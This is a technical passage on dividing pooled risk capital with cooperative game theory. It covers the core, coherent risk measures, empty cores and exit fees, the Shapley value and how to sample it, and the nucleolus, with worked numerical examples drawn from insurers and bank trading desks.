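In Example A the left side is 115 and the right side is 107, which leaves a margin of 8. In Example B both sides are 24, and the core contains only one split.

*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derives the theorem from asset pricing theory. Like much of the mathematical literature, it uses "core" only for games that divide a gain and "anti-core" for the version with ceilings.

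### Why coherent risk measures leave one

For a pool that measures its risk coherently, the condition always holds. The proof, which Csóka and colleagues adapt from Denault's, needs only two of the four properties of a coherent measure. Write ρ for the risk measure and L_S for the combined loss of group S. For any permitted weights,

Σ λ_S c(S) = Σ ρ(λ_S L_S) ≥ ρ(Σ λ_S L_S) = ρ(Σ L_i) = c(N).

The first step uses positive homogeneity to move the weight inside the measure, and the second uses subadditivity. The third holds because each member's slices add up to its whole loss. The same argument works inside any smaller group, so every group that might break away could also find an acceptable split of its own cost. Game theorists call such a game totally balanced.

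When capital is the largest loss, an even quicker method produces an actual split by charging each member what it loses in the pool's worst state. The charges add up to c(N), and no group pays more than its own largest loss, because that loss is the maximum over all states, including the pool's worst one. In Example A the worst state is state 2, and the split is (3, 4, 100). In Example B the split is (10, 4, 10), which is the only acceptable one.

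Blier-Wong and Lauzier extend the guarantee to members who measure risk differently and can redistribute their losses. Suppose each group S shares its losses in the cheapest way, with member i bearing Y_i(S). If member i instead bears Σ λ_S Y_i(S), summed over the groups that include i, the members together cover the pool's total loss in every state. Since each member's weights add up to 1, its new loss is a weighted average of its losses in those groups. Under a convex measure, the risk of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the risks, so the pool's cost is at most Σ λ_S c(S). This version of the proof doesn't use positive homogeneity.

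Positive homogeneity does matter when a single measure is applied to each group's combined loss. Suppose a portfolio twice as large needs more than twice the capital, as it might if large positions are hard to sell. Two members with identical portfolios then need more capital together than apart. Blier-Wong and Lauzier cite a 2009 result by Tsanakas that such a rule creates an incentive to break portfolios into ever smaller pieces. An acceptable split of the capital is then no longer guaranteed. Value-at-risk can rule one out in a simpler way. For the two loans at the 95% level, both ceilings are 0 but the pool has to collect 100.

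### Every totally balanced table is possible

Csóka and colleagues also proved the converse, that every totally balanced table of costs is the capital table of some pool that uses a coherent measure. That measure can always be the largest loss. Their construction creates one state of the world for each group. In that state, the group's members lose amounts that form an acceptable split of the group's own cost, and everyone outside the group does well enough that the state doesn't raise any larger group's largest loss. Each group's largest loss then occurs in its own state and equals its cost.

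Four states are enough to produce a table in which any one member needs 10, any two need 12, and all three need 18. In one state, all three members lose 6. In each of the other three, a different member loses 10 and the others lose nothing. The largest loss across the four states is therefore 10 for any one member, 12 for any two and 18 for all three.

The converse provides a further check on the table of group costs. If half the sum of three pair costs is below the cost of the trio, no coherent measure could have produced the figures, even if every merger in the table saves capital. An analyst who got such figures from expected shortfall with common scenarios has made a mistake. Discouragingly, the converse also shows that coherence guarantees total balancedness and nothing more. Any method of division that gives bad results on some totally balanced table therefore gives bad results in some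 capital pool as well.

A second result in the same paper concerns pools whose members' losses always add up to the same total. Suppose three members lose (6, 4, 2) in one state, (2, 6, 4) in the next and (4, 2, 6) in the last. One member alone needs capital of 6, and any pair needs 10. The pool loses 12 in every state, so every state is its worst, and charging members their losses in any one of the three gives an acceptable split. With (6, 4, 2), member 1 pays its full stand-alone cost, while member 3 saves 4. With (2, 6, 4), member 1 saves 4 and member 2 saves nothing.

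Csóka and colleagues proved that if the total is riskless and the measure is coherent, then for each group some split in the core charges that group exactly what it would need alone. They conclude that a regulator has wide discretion over who benefits, and may leave a group with no saving without making the split unstable. The same can happen when the total is risky. In Example A, the pool's loss varies between 20 and 107, and each group still pays its full ceiling at some corner of the core. It doesn't happen in Example B, where member 2 has a ceiling of 10 but pays 4 in the only acceptable split.

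### A pool that nobody can divide

If the last figure in the table is raised from 18 to 20, one member needs 10, any two need 12 and all three need 20. Pooling still saves capital at every step, because two members save 8 by pooling, and a third adds 8 to the requirement but would need 10 alone. Yet no split is acceptable. Each member belongs to two of the three pairs, so the payments of the three pairs always add up to 40. Their ceilings add up to only 36, so at least one pair must pay more than its ceiling of 12.

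No coherent measure produces such a table, but value-at-risk can. Suppose there are three states in which two of the members lose 10 each, with a different pair each time, and three more in which two members lose 6 each. Each of the six states has a 3% probability, and nobody loses anything in the remaining 82% of cases.

| Group | Value-at-risk, 95% | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
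| One member | 10 | 10 |
| Two members | 12 | 16.8 |
| All three | 20 | 20 |

Each pair has a 3% chance of losing 20, when both members lose 10, and another 3% chance of losing 12. Value-at-risk at this level ignores the loss of 20 because its probability is below 5%, so the pair's cost is only 12. Expected shortfall includes that loss, which raises the pair's cost to 16.8 and makes an equal split of 6.67 each acceptable.

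When the core is empty, it is useless to ask who subsidizes whom. Each member adds 20 − 12 = 8 to the cost of the other two, so the three floors add up to 24, but the pool needs only 20. Under the equal split, every member pays less than its floor, so any two members can truthfully say that they subsidize the third.

Leaving does not produce a stable arrangement either. Suppose members 1 and 2 leave and pay 6 each, while member 3 pays 10 alone. Member 3 can then offer member 1 a pair in which member 1 pays 5 and member 3 pays 7. Member 2, now paying 10 alone, can draw member 3 away by offering to share 12 equally, and so on. Blier-Wong and Lauzier point out that no side payments can help in such a pool, since every possible price leaves some group better off outside.

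Empty cores arise when the gains from pooling are large for medium-sized groups but grow more slowly as further members join. Young and colleagues give an example with seven identical users who save 63 together, where any five of them could save 48. However the 63 is divided, some group of five will receive at most 45, and they will object because they could save more on their own. When members are identical, the core is non-empty only if the cost per member is at least as low in the full pool as in any smaller group. In the table above, the cost per member is 6 in a pair and 6.67 in the full pool, so the core is empty.

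### The least core and other remedies

If some group must overpay, the pool can make the largest overpayment as small as possible by solving the program that minimises e. *On the closest balanced game* (2026) defines the least core as the set of splits that pass when every limit is relaxed by the smallest e that lets any split pass. That e is positive only when the core is empty.

For the pool above, the three pairs' payments add up to 40 and may total at most 36 + 3e, so e is at least 4/3. The equal split reaches this bound. Each member pays 6.67, so each pair pays 13.33, which is 4/3 more than it would need alone. No other split reaches the bound, because all three pairs would have to pay the same amount.

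The number can serve as an exit fee. Young and colleagues describe the least core as the result of the smallest uniform tax on breakaway groups that keeps everyone together. If any group that leaves has to pay 4/3, a departing pair spends 12 + 4/3 and gains nothing. A fee of 2/3 for each departing member has the same effect on pairs. If the fee works, nobody leaves and nobody pays it. But members have to agree to it before they know who will want to leave, and somebody must be able to enforce it, which is easier among insurers in one country than among sovereign states.

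A sponsor could instead pay part of the bill. The three members can pay at most half of 36, or 18, without breaking a ceiling, so a subsidy of 2 is enough, and each member then pays 6. Unlike the exit fee, the subsidy is money the sponsor actually spends, for as long as the pool lasts.

The members could also form smaller pools. A pair and a single member would hold 12 + 10 = 22 in total, 2 more than the full pool needs. The pair would need a binding contract too, because the member left outside will keep making offers. Smaller pools work better where the members fall into natural clusters, each of which needs little capital by itself and gains little from joining the others.

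Before choosing any of these, the pool should check whether the core is really empty or only appears so because the table is inaccurate. *On the closest balanced game* gives an algorithm, for up to 20 members, that finds the table with a non-empty core closest to the given one, measured by the sum of squared changes. With the total held at 20, that table raises each pair's cost from 12 to 13.33 and leaves the single members at 10. If the estimates of the pair costs could easily be wrong by 11%, simulating more scenarios is an easier first step than negotiating an exit fee. If they are accurate, adjusting the table won't help, because a pair that leaves will still need only 12.

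## Computing the Shapley value

The core of Example A contains many splits, so members who want a single split need a further rule. The best known is the Shapley value, which assigns each member the average amount they add to the cost across all possible orders of joining.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

Suppose the members of Example A join the pool one at a time, and each pays the capital that its arrival adds. Member 1 pays 10 if it comes first, 5 if it joins when only member 3 is in the pool, and 2 if it comes last. The members have no natural order, and any single order would arbitrarily favour somebody, so the Shapley value averages each member's payment over all six possible orders.

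| Order of joining | Member 1 adds | Member 2 adds | Member 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 87 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 2 | 95 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 10 | 87 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 10 | 95 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 94 |

Every row adds up to 107, because the three arrivals raise the pool's cost from zero to 107. The averages therefore add up to 107 as well.

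Many orders repeat the same calculation. Member 3 adds 87 whenever it comes last, whichever of the others came first. Collecting such repeats gives the usual formula, in which n is the number of members and |S| the number in group S:

x_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three members, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single member and 1/3 for the pair, so member 1 pays 10/3 + 10/6 + 5/6 + 2/3 = 6.5.

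In a pool of n members, the two extreme cases, joining first and joining last, each have a weight of 1/n. In a pool of 12, a member could join 2,048 different groups, yet these two cases together have a sixth of the total weight.

### Shapley's four axioms

Shapley derived the rule from four requirements. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2018), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, state them in general terms, and for capital they mean the following:

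- Efficiency: the shares add up to the capital the pool needs, with no surplus or shortfall.
- Equal treatment: two members who add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- Null member: a member who adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- Additivity: if the requirement is the sum of two separate requirements, each member pays the sum of its shares in the two.

Equal treatment depends on what members add to groups, not on their losses taken alone. Members 1 and 2 of Example A have different losses in three of the four states, but they add the same amounts, so both pay 6.5. In Example B, all three members lose 10 or 4 with equal probability, but member 2 pays less than the others.

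Together, the four requirements determine each member's share. In Example A, pooling member 3 with either of the other members saves 5, and pooling all three saves 13, which is 3 more than those two savings combined. Additivity lets the members divide the two savings of 5 and the extra 3 separately. Member 2 contributes nothing to the saving of members 1 and 3, so they get 2.5 each. Likewise, members 2 and 3 get 2.5 each from their saving. All three members are needed for the extra 3, so each gets 1. Member 1 therefore pays 10 − 2.5 − 1 = 6.5, and member 3 pays 100 − 2.5 − 2.5 − 1 = 94.

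In Example B, members 1 and 2 save 6 as a pair, and so do members 2 and 3, but the whole pool saves only 6. The two pair savings add up to 12, which is 6 more than the pool saves, so each of the three members gives back 2. Members 1 and 3 each pay 10 − 3 + 2 = 9, and member 2 pays 10 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 6.

Csóka and Pintér raise two objections to basing a capital rule on these requirements. The first is that Shapley's proof covers all possible tables of costs. If a rule has to work on fewer tables, other rules may also meet the requirements, and in 2015 they considered it an open question whether this happens for risk capital. It doesn't happen for coherent measures. The only piece of Example B that no coherent measure could produce is the 6 that the members give back, because pooling simply costs extra in that table. The analyst can instead add to Example B a table in which the three members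 together save 6 and no smaller group saves anything. The sum contains only the two pair savings. All the tables involved now have a core in every group, so some coherent pool could produce each of them, and additivity gives (9, 6, 9) as before. The same step works for any coherent pool.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that additivity concerns adding requirements, while firms usually add losses. Suppose an insurer loses (10, 0) on property and (0, 10) on motor cover in two states, and holds capital equal to its largest loss. Each line needs 10 on its own, but the combined business also needs only 10. Additivity does not restrict how the shares for the combined business relate to the shares for the two lines, except when the lines' losses rise and fall together. This makes it hard to defend as a general principle of fairness. Young later derived the Shapley value without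 it, using strong monotonicity instead.

Additivity is useful when a regulator adds separate requirements together. Under Basel 2.5, the international rules for banks' trading books that followed the 2008 crisis, a bank adds up a value-at-risk based on recent markets, another based on a period of stress, and a charge for defaults and downgrades. The simulation for the third is too slow to repeat for thousands of groups. Scaringi and Bianchetti suggest computing the Shapley value for the first two and dividing the third in proportion to each unit's stand-alone figure.

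### When the result lies in the core

The split (6.5, 6.5, 94) is in the core of Example A. Each member pays less than it would need alone. Members 1 and 2 together pay 13, while they would need 20 as a pair, and the other two pairs each pay 100.5, while they would need 105. Submodularity guarantees that the split is in the core. Costs are submodular if no member adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it. Member 1 adds 10 on its own, 10 when it joins member 2, 5 when it joins member 3 and 2 when it joins both. The other members' additions also never rise as the group grows.

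To see why this is enough, take one order of joining and any group S. When a member of S joins, the pool contains the members of S who came earlier, and perhaps some outsiders. Submodularity means that the outsiders can't increase what the new member adds. The members of S therefore pay at most c(S) in total, which is what they would pay if they joined in the same order without outsiders. Each order thus gives a split in the core, and so the average of these splits, the Shapley value, is also in the core. The rows of the table above are the five corners of Example A's core, with (10, 10, 87) appearing twice.

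Example B has no such guarantee. Member 1 adds only 4 to member 2, whose bad state is member 1's good state, but it adds 10 to members 2 and 3 together, because member 3 has already used up the hedge. Under the value (9, 6, 9), members 1 and 2 pay 15 together but would need only 14 as a pair. The same is true of members 2 and 3. The only acceptable split is (10, 4, 10). Csóka and Pintér use a pool with the same pattern to prove that the value can fall outside the core. They also measure risk by the largest loss, which is a coherent measure, so coherence doesn't prevent the problem.

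If pooling never raises the cost, the Shapley value charges no single member more than it would need alone. Each member then adds at most that amount to any group it joins, so the average of its additions can't exceed that amount either. This argument fails for larger groups, as the two overcharged pairs in Example B show. The ceilings that Scaringi and Bianchetti infer from subadditivity therefore don't hold for every group, even under the Shapley value.

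Submodularity is sufficient but not necessary. With three members and costs that pooling never raises, there is an exact test. Write a₀ for what a member adds to the empty pool, a₁ and a₂ for what it adds to each of the others singly, and a₃ for what it adds to both. Putting the formula into the pair ceilings shows that the value is in the core exactly when

(2a₀ + a₁ + a₂) ÷ 4 ≥ a₃

for every member. Member 1 of Example B fails, since (20 + 4 + 10) ÷ 4 = 8.5 is less than 10. Member 1 of Example A passes easily, with 8.75 against 2. For larger pools, Csóka and Pintér knew of no exact condition of this kind, and they cite simulations in which the value missed the core in about 40 to 60% of pools with three or four divisions. A pool that has computed the value should therefore check it against the group ceilings.

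### A short formula for variance

For one measure of risk, nobody needs to go through the groups. If a group's cost is the variance of its total loss (the square of the standard deviation), Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that

x_i = Cov(L_i, L_N),

the covariance between member i's loss and the pool's total loss. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

When member i joins a group, the group's variance rises by Var(L_i) plus 2 × Cov(L_i, L_j) for each member j already there. Each other member comes before i in half of the orders, so the average increase is Var(L_i) plus one covariance with each other member. This sum equals the covariance of L_i with the pool's total loss. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or any other particular distribution, and the amount of computation grows only with the square of the number of members.

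In Example B, the pool loses 3 more than its average in the first state and 3 less in the second. The losses of members 1 and 3 move by the same amount and in the same direction as the pool's, so each has a share of 9. Member 2's loss moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so its share is −9. The shares add up to 9, the variance of the pool's loss. If the members' losses offset each other so that the pool's loss is certain, every share is zero, however volatile each member's loss is.

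However, variance is a poor measure of capital. Doubling a portfolio quadruples its variance, so two members with identical losses would seem to need twice as much capital together as apart. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that variance is submodular when no two members' losses have a positive covariance, and supermodular when no two have a negative covariance. Most insurers and lenders have at least some risks that rise together, so the first condition usually fails.

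The standard deviation avoids this problem, but the Shapley value then has no comparably simple formula. Borch's two companies, described in the first part, need safety margins of 9 and 12 separately and 15 together, a saving of 6. With two members, the Shapley value always splits the saving equally, so the companies provide margins of 6 and 9. Dividing the 15 in proportion to the covariances, 9 and 16, would give 5.4 and 9.6. This shortcut does not require listing the groups, but it is a different rule, and here it gives the smaller company more than half of the saving.

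### How much work the exact method takes

Other measures require the cost of every group, and the number of groups doubles with each new member. Scaringi and Bianchetti count n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ risk calculations, one for each pairing of a unit with a group it might join. They timed a laptop computing value-at-risk from simulated normal losses and extrapolated the times for the largest cases. The times below are for 1,000 scenarios.

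| Units | Their count of calculations | Different groups | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 15 | under 0.1 seconds |
| 12 | 24,576 | 4,095 | 6.7 seconds |
| 24 | 201,326,592 | 16,777,215 | 15.1 hours |

With 27 units and 100,000 scenarios, their estimate is 294 days.

The count assumes a simple program that recalculates a group's cost for each of its members, as they acknowledge. There are only 2ⁿ − 1 different groups, so a program that stores each group's cost does about one-twelfth of the work for 24 units, which would cut the time from 15 hours to a little over an hour. The number of groups still doubles with each added unit, however, and a bank with 40 desks would have about a trillion.

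### Sampling the orders

Mann and Shapley avoided the full list in 1960 by averaging over a random sample of orders. Scaringi and Bianchetti use a version that pairs each order with its reverse:

1. Set a tally of zero for every unit.
2. Draw a random order of all the units.
3. Starting from an empty pool, add the units one at a time in that order. Add their losses scenario by scenario, calculate the capital after each arrival, and credit the increase to the unit that has just joined.
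4. Do the same with the order reversed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and divide each tally by the number of orders used.

The program keeps the previous capital figure as each unit arrives, so it needs only one new risk calculation per unit. Revaluing the instruments is usually the slow part, and the program does this only once, before the sampling starts.

Reversing the order helps because a member that joins early in one order joins late in the other. In Example A, the amount member 1 adds ranges from 2 to 10 over single orders, but its average over an order and its reverse is always 6 or 7.5. For variance, one such pair gives the exact value, since every other member comes before member i in exactly one of the two orders. The error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

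In every sampled order, the additions sum to the full capital. For the order 1, 3, 2 in Example A, they are (10 − 0) + (105 − 10) + (107 − 105). The intermediate figures cancel, which leaves 107. Sampling error can therefore move capital from one unit to another but cannot change the total. It can also give slightly different shares to two units that should receive the same share under equal treatment, or push a split just over a group's ceiling.

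Capital shares can add up to the correct total and still be wrong for individual units, as happens with the algorithm as Scaringi and Bianchetti print it. At each position, it averages the capital in the order and in its reverse, then credits the whole increase in that average to the unit at that position in the forward order. Half of that increase usually belongs to a different unit. For Example A, the printed steps converge to about (21.1, 21.1, 64.8) instead of (6.5, 6.5, 94). Both sets of shares add up to 107, but the printed steps assign each small member more than twice the capital it would need alone. Their test used 20 units with independent losses from the same normal distribution, so all the true shares were equal and crediting the wrong unit made no difference on average. Crediting each unit with its own increase in both orders, as in the steps above, removes the error.

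They recommend switching from the exact method to sampling at about 10 to 14 units, depending on the number of orders sampled. That range comes from an unoptimised count, which assumes the program doesn't store group costs. If it does store them, the exact method takes less work than sampling 5,000 pairs of orders up to about 17 units. At 24 units, the same sample needs about 230,000 risk calculations, compared with 16.8 million for the exact method.

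### Negative shares

A member that lowers the cost of most groups it joins can have a negative share. If we subtract 10 from member 2's loss in every state of Example B, member 2 gains 6 in the first state and breaks even in the second. The pool then needs 14 in capital, and the Shapley value is (9, −4, 9). Members 1 and 3 contribute 18 in total, of which 4 goes to member 2 for its hedge.

A pool of insurers can pay the 4. Inside a bank, a negative share is more awkward, because a desk's return on capital makes no sense when its capital is below zero. A very small unit can also get a negative share, since the amounts it adds are close to zero and may have either sign. Scaringi and Bianchetti found negative shares in simple tests and on a realistic trading book, though Denault had hoped they would be rare.

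In 2020, Liu proposed fixes that change the negative additions before averaging, but the resulting shares no longer add up to the total. Scaringi and Bianchetti instead correct the finished shares, using two methods. One sets negative shares to zero, and the other removes their minus signs. Both then scale all the shares by the same factor so that they add up to the total.

| | Shapley value | Negative shares set to zero | Minus signs removed |
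|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 9 | 7 | 5.73 |
| Member 2 | −4 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Member 3 | 9 | 7 | 5.73 |
| Members 1 and 2 together | 5 | 7 | 8.27 |

Both corrections keep efficiency, equal treatment and the rule that a null member pays nothing. Only the Shapley value meets these three requirements and additivity, so both corrections must violate additivity. The scaling causes the violation, and it also affects members unconnected with the hedge. If a fourth member whose loss is always 5 joined this pool, it would add exactly 5 to the capital of every group it joined. Its Shapley share would be 5, but it would pay only 4.13 after the first correction.

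The corrections also move the split further from the core. Members 1 and 2 need only 4 as a pair, and the Shapley value already overcharges them by 1. Setting negative shares to zero raises the overcharge to 3, and removing the minus signs raises it to more than 4.

Removing the minus signs also charges a hedge as if it were a risk of the same size, which is a worse defect. Member 2 needs no capital alone but pays 2.55. If its gain in the first state rises from 6 to 9, it reduces the requirement of members 1 and 3 by 9 instead of 6, and adds the same as before to every smaller group. Its Shapley share falls from −4 to −5, but its corrected charge rises from 2.55 to 2.62, so a desk judged on the corrected charge would have a reason to hedge less.

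For Scaringi and Bianchetti, the choice depends on the circumstances. Setting negative shares to zero seems safer for reports that cannot show a negative number, but the original shares are a better guide when a bank decides whether to close or expand a desk.

### Units inside larger units

Banks have desks inside departments and departments inside divisions. Calculating the Shapley value separately at each level usually gives desks shares that don't add up to their department's share. Suppose members 1 and 3 of Example A form one division and member 2 is a division by itself. The first division needs 105 alone, the second needs 10, and pooling saves them 8. The Shapley value splits the saving equally, so the divisions' shares are 101 and 6. But calculating it for the three members separately gives members 1 and 3 a total of 100.5 and member 2 a share of 6.5.

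Merging some units can change the shares of the others, depending on the risk measure. This never happens under variance, because each unit's share is its covariance with the total and covariances add up, but it can happen under the standard deviation. For three independent units with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, formulas from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give the first unit a share of 0.45 when all three are separate and 0.57 when the other two are merged.

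Scaringi and Bianchetti describe three ways to make the shares at different levels agree. One is a proportional top-down method, which takes the divisions' shares as given and scales the units' shares to match. Member 1 then pays 6.53 and member 3 pays 94.47, which add up to 101. The scale factor becomes unstable if a division's units hedge each other so well that their shares add up to nearly zero.

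A constrained top-down method limits the calculation to the units of one division at a time. According to Scaringi and Bianchetti, the totals then agree by construction. This is true if whole divisions join in random order and the units of each division join consecutively, in which case member 1 pays 6.75 and member 3 pays 94.25. If the analyst looks at a division in isolation, its units' shares add up to the 105 it would need alone and still have to be scaled. The method saves a lot of computing but ignores much of the hedging between desks in different divisions.

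Both top-down methods can break equal treatment between units. Members 1 and 2 add the same amount to every group, yet member 2 pays 6 while member 1 pays 6.53 or 6.75, only because they belong to different divisions. The bottom-up method avoids this by calculating the value once, for the smallest units, and adding up their shares to get 100.5 and 6.5 for the divisions. The smallest units then keep all four properties. However, this method requires a calculation at the level with the most units, where sampling may be the only practical approach. Where the calculation is feasible, the bottom-up method is the easiest to defend to the people who pay the charges.

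### Results on bank portfolios

Scaringi and Bianchetti applied these methods to a realistic trading book with hundreds of thousands of instruments, arranged in levels of 4, 12 and 24 desks. They divided the sum of the ordinary and stressed value-at-risk at the 99% level, each based on 250 days of market data. They calculated the allocation exactly for the first two levels and estimated it from 5,000 pairs of desk orderings for the third.

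At the top level, one desk had the largest stand-alone requirement, so a proportional rule gave it the largest charge. The Shapley value gave it a much smaller share because, in the period of stress, its gains and losses tended to offset those of two other large desks, and it added almost nothing to the combined requirement of the other three. Another desk's share was negative but negligible. Negative shares were more common at the lower levels, because smaller portfolios are less diversified internally.

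They also tested the equity part of the standard calculation in the newer Basel rules, with 4 portfolios at one level and 9 at the next. The portfolio with the largest exposures still received the largest charge, but the Shapley value moved part of it to other desks. Only one portfolio had a negative share, −0.1% of the total.

The sampled shares for the 24 desks had very small estimated errors, but those errors measure only how much the results vary from sample to sample. If the program followed the printed algorithm, the shares converged to the wrong figures and are probably too close together. The exact results for 4, 9 and 12 units don't depend on that algorithm.

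They conclude from these tests, and from simpler ones with normal losses, that the Shapley value is the best compromise between simplicity, mathematical properties, representation of risk and computing time. A proportional rule is quicker and never gives a negative share if the stand-alone figures are positive, but it ignores hedging. Charging each unit in proportion to what it adds to all the others leaves out what it adds to smaller groups, and becomes unstable when the additions used are close to zero. The Euler rule, which is based on the effect of a small change in each unit's size, needs approximations when a bank estimates value-at-risk from a limited set of scenarios. In a test with five units, one of which tended to offset the other four, the Euler rule gave that unit a small negative share. The Shapley value gave it a positive share, 73% smaller than under the proportional rule.

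The case is persuasive for a bank that wants a report of which desks use its capital and has the computing power to produce one. It is weaker as a case for fairness, because the comparison doesn't test whether any group of desks is allocated more capital than it would need alone. That test would have taken almost no extra work at the levels with 4 and 12 desks, where the exact calculation already gives the capital of every group.

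## Choosing a split inside the core: the nucleolus and the separable-cost methods

The Shapley value always gives a single split, but in Example B that split is outside the core. A pool that wants a single split that overcharges no group can choose one from the core instead. In 1969 David Schmeidler proposed choosing the split that does most for the worst-off group, and called it the nucleolus. Engineers who shared the cost of dams had used a simpler method since the 1930s. They charged each user what it added to the total cost, then divided the rest by a formula.

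### The nucleolus of Example A

The saving of a group S is c(S) − x(S), the capital it would need alone minus what it pays. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Members 1 and 2 of Example A are interchangeable, so each pays the same amount a, and member 3 pays the remaining 107 − 2a.

| Group | Saving | Saving when a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
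| Member 1 alone, or member 2 alone | 10 − a | 4 |
| Member 3 alone | 2a − 7 | 5 |
| Members 1 and 2 | 20 − 2a | 8 |
| Members 1 and 3, or members 2 and 3 | a − 2 | 4 |

Increasing a reduces each small member's savings and adds the same amount to the combined savings of the other two members. Both savings equal 4 at a = 6, and any other value of a leaves some group with savings below 4. The nucleolus is therefore (6, 6, 95).

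We don't need to assume equal shares. Member 1 and the pair of members 2 and 3 pay the whole 107 between them, so their savings add up to 10 + 105 − 107 = 8. Each can save 4 only if member 1 pays 6, and the same argument determines member 2's share.

Under the Shapley value, (6.5, 6.5, 94), each small member saves 3.5. The nucleolus increases that saving to 4 by raising member 3's charge from 94 to 95. If the core contains any split, the smallest saving can be at least zero. The nucleolus makes the smallest saving as large as possible, so it is then in the core. In Example B, the nucleolus has to be (10, 4, 10).

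Only a few of the group costs determine the nucleolus. In Example A, it would still be (6, 6, 95) if member 3 needed 99 or 105 alone instead of 100. Such an error in the estimate therefore wouldn't change the split, but member 3 also gets no credit if its stand-alone requirement really falls from 105 to 99.

### The general procedure

For larger pools, the calculation starts with the linear program for the least core. Write u for −e, so that the program makes u, the smallest saving of any group, as large as possible. In Example A it has only one solution, but other pools need more rounds:

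1. Solve the program and record u.
2. Find the groups whose saving equals u in every optimal solution, and fix their total payments.
3. Drop any group whose payment follows from the fixed ones, and maximise the smallest saving among the groups that remain.
4. Repeat until only one split is left.

In the earlier pool, members 1 and 3 each lose 10 in one state, and members 2 and 4 each lose 10 in another. Members 1 and 2 need 10 as a pair, as do members 3 and 4, and the whole pool needs 20, so neither pair can save anything. The same is true of members 1 and 4, and of members 2 and 3. The first program therefore gives u = 0 and leaves every split of the form (t, 10 − t, t, 10 − t). Among the other groups, the smallest saving is the lower of t and 10 − t. The second program maximizes this saving by setting t = 5, so each member pays 5.

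The word "every" in step 2 matters because a solver might return (10, 0, 10, 0) from the first program, a solution in which members 1 and 3 also happen to save nothing. Fixing their payments then would make an arbitrary choice final. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (2008) avoids this by choosing a solution from the interior of the optimal set, and its method needs at most n programs for n members. Step 3 matters for speed. An older version by Kopelowitz keeps the groups whose payments are already settled, and *On the Complexity of Nucleolus Computation for Bipartite b-Matching Games* (2021) gives only an exponential bound on the number of programs it needs.

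Each program still has a constraint for every group, and random sampling is less useful here than for the Shapley value because a sample can miss the group that saves least. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for all large pools. The problem is easier when costs are submodular. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer, 2025) corrects an earlier unpublished method that breaks such a pool into smaller ones.

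In Example A, which is submodular, the first program fixes member 1's payment at 6, leaving 101 for members 2 and 3 to pay. Each one's new stand-alone cost is the lower of its original stand-alone cost and its joint cost with member 1, minus member 1's payment of 6. For member 2, this is the lower of 10 and 20 − 6 = 14, and for member 3, the lower of 100 and 105 − 6 = 99. The new costs, 10 and 99, add up to 109, which is 8 more than the 101 to be paid. Members 2 and 3 split this saving equally, so they pay 6 and 95. Example B isn't submodular, so this shortcut may not work for every capital pool.

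Checking a proposed nucleolus takes less work than finding one. When the core is non-empty, the analyst can use the Kohlberg criterion, which requires that at every level of saving, the groups that save that much or less form a balanced family. At (6, 6, 95), the groups that save 4 are member 1, member 2, and each of them with member 3. These four groups are balanced because a weight of ½ on each gives every member a total weight of 1. The weighted sum of their savings is therefore the same for every split, so no split can raise all four. Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen (2020), in *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games*, consider the criterion powerful up to about 15 members and harder to use beyond that. They also published open-source code for moderately large games.

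### Savings per head and in proportion

A saving of 4 is 40% of what member 1 would need alone, but less than 4% of the 105 that members 2 and 3 would need as a pair. The nucleolus treats the two savings as equal. Young and colleagues describe variants that correspond to different exit fees. The ordinary nucleolus corresponds to charging the same fee to every group that leaves, whatever its size. A fee for each departing member gives a version that compares savings per head, and a fee proportional to what is at stake gives a proportional version.

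In Example A, the per-head version gives (7.33, 7.33, 92.33). Member 1 saves 2.67, and members 2 and 3 together save 5.33, or 2.67 each. Young and colleagues object that this version can charge a member more than it would need alone, and can give part of the saving to a member that contributes none. Both faults require an empty core, so neither can occur in a pool with a coherent risk measure. A more serious problem for capital is that the number of heads depends on how the business is divided into units.

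A proportional version of the nucleolus is more appealing when members are unequal. In Lemaire's *An Application of Game Theory*, three actuarial associations pool deposits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3 million Belgian francs to reach the 3 million that earns 12% interest. The ordinary nucleolus gives them rates of 11.71%, 11.08% and 16.5%. The smallest depositor gets the highest rate because the pool would fall short of 3 million without it. The proportional nucleolus gives all three 12%. With deposits of 1.7, 1.4 and 0.3 million, the smallest is no longer needed to reach the threshold, and its rate falls to 8%. Lemaire recommends the proportional version to insurers, partly because participants think in percentages, while the ordinary version adds and subtracts amounts.

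The name covers two different rules, however. Lemaire's formula divides each group's saving by its cost c(S). Young and colleagues instead compare what a group saves in the full pool with what its members could save by pooling among themselves. One of Lemaire's own examples, about three insurers who share the travel costs of a claims expert, follows their rule and not the printed formula. In Example A the difference is large:

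- Dividing by cost gives (9.30, 9.30, 88.39). Each small member saves 7% of its stand-alone cost, and so does each pair that includes member 3.
- Dividing by what the group could save by itself gives (10, 10, 87). Member 3 gets the entire saving of 13, because only groups that include it can save anything without the rest of the pool.

Both results are in the core, but members 1 and 2 would have little reason to accept the second. A contract that adopts the proportional nucleolus should therefore include the formula.

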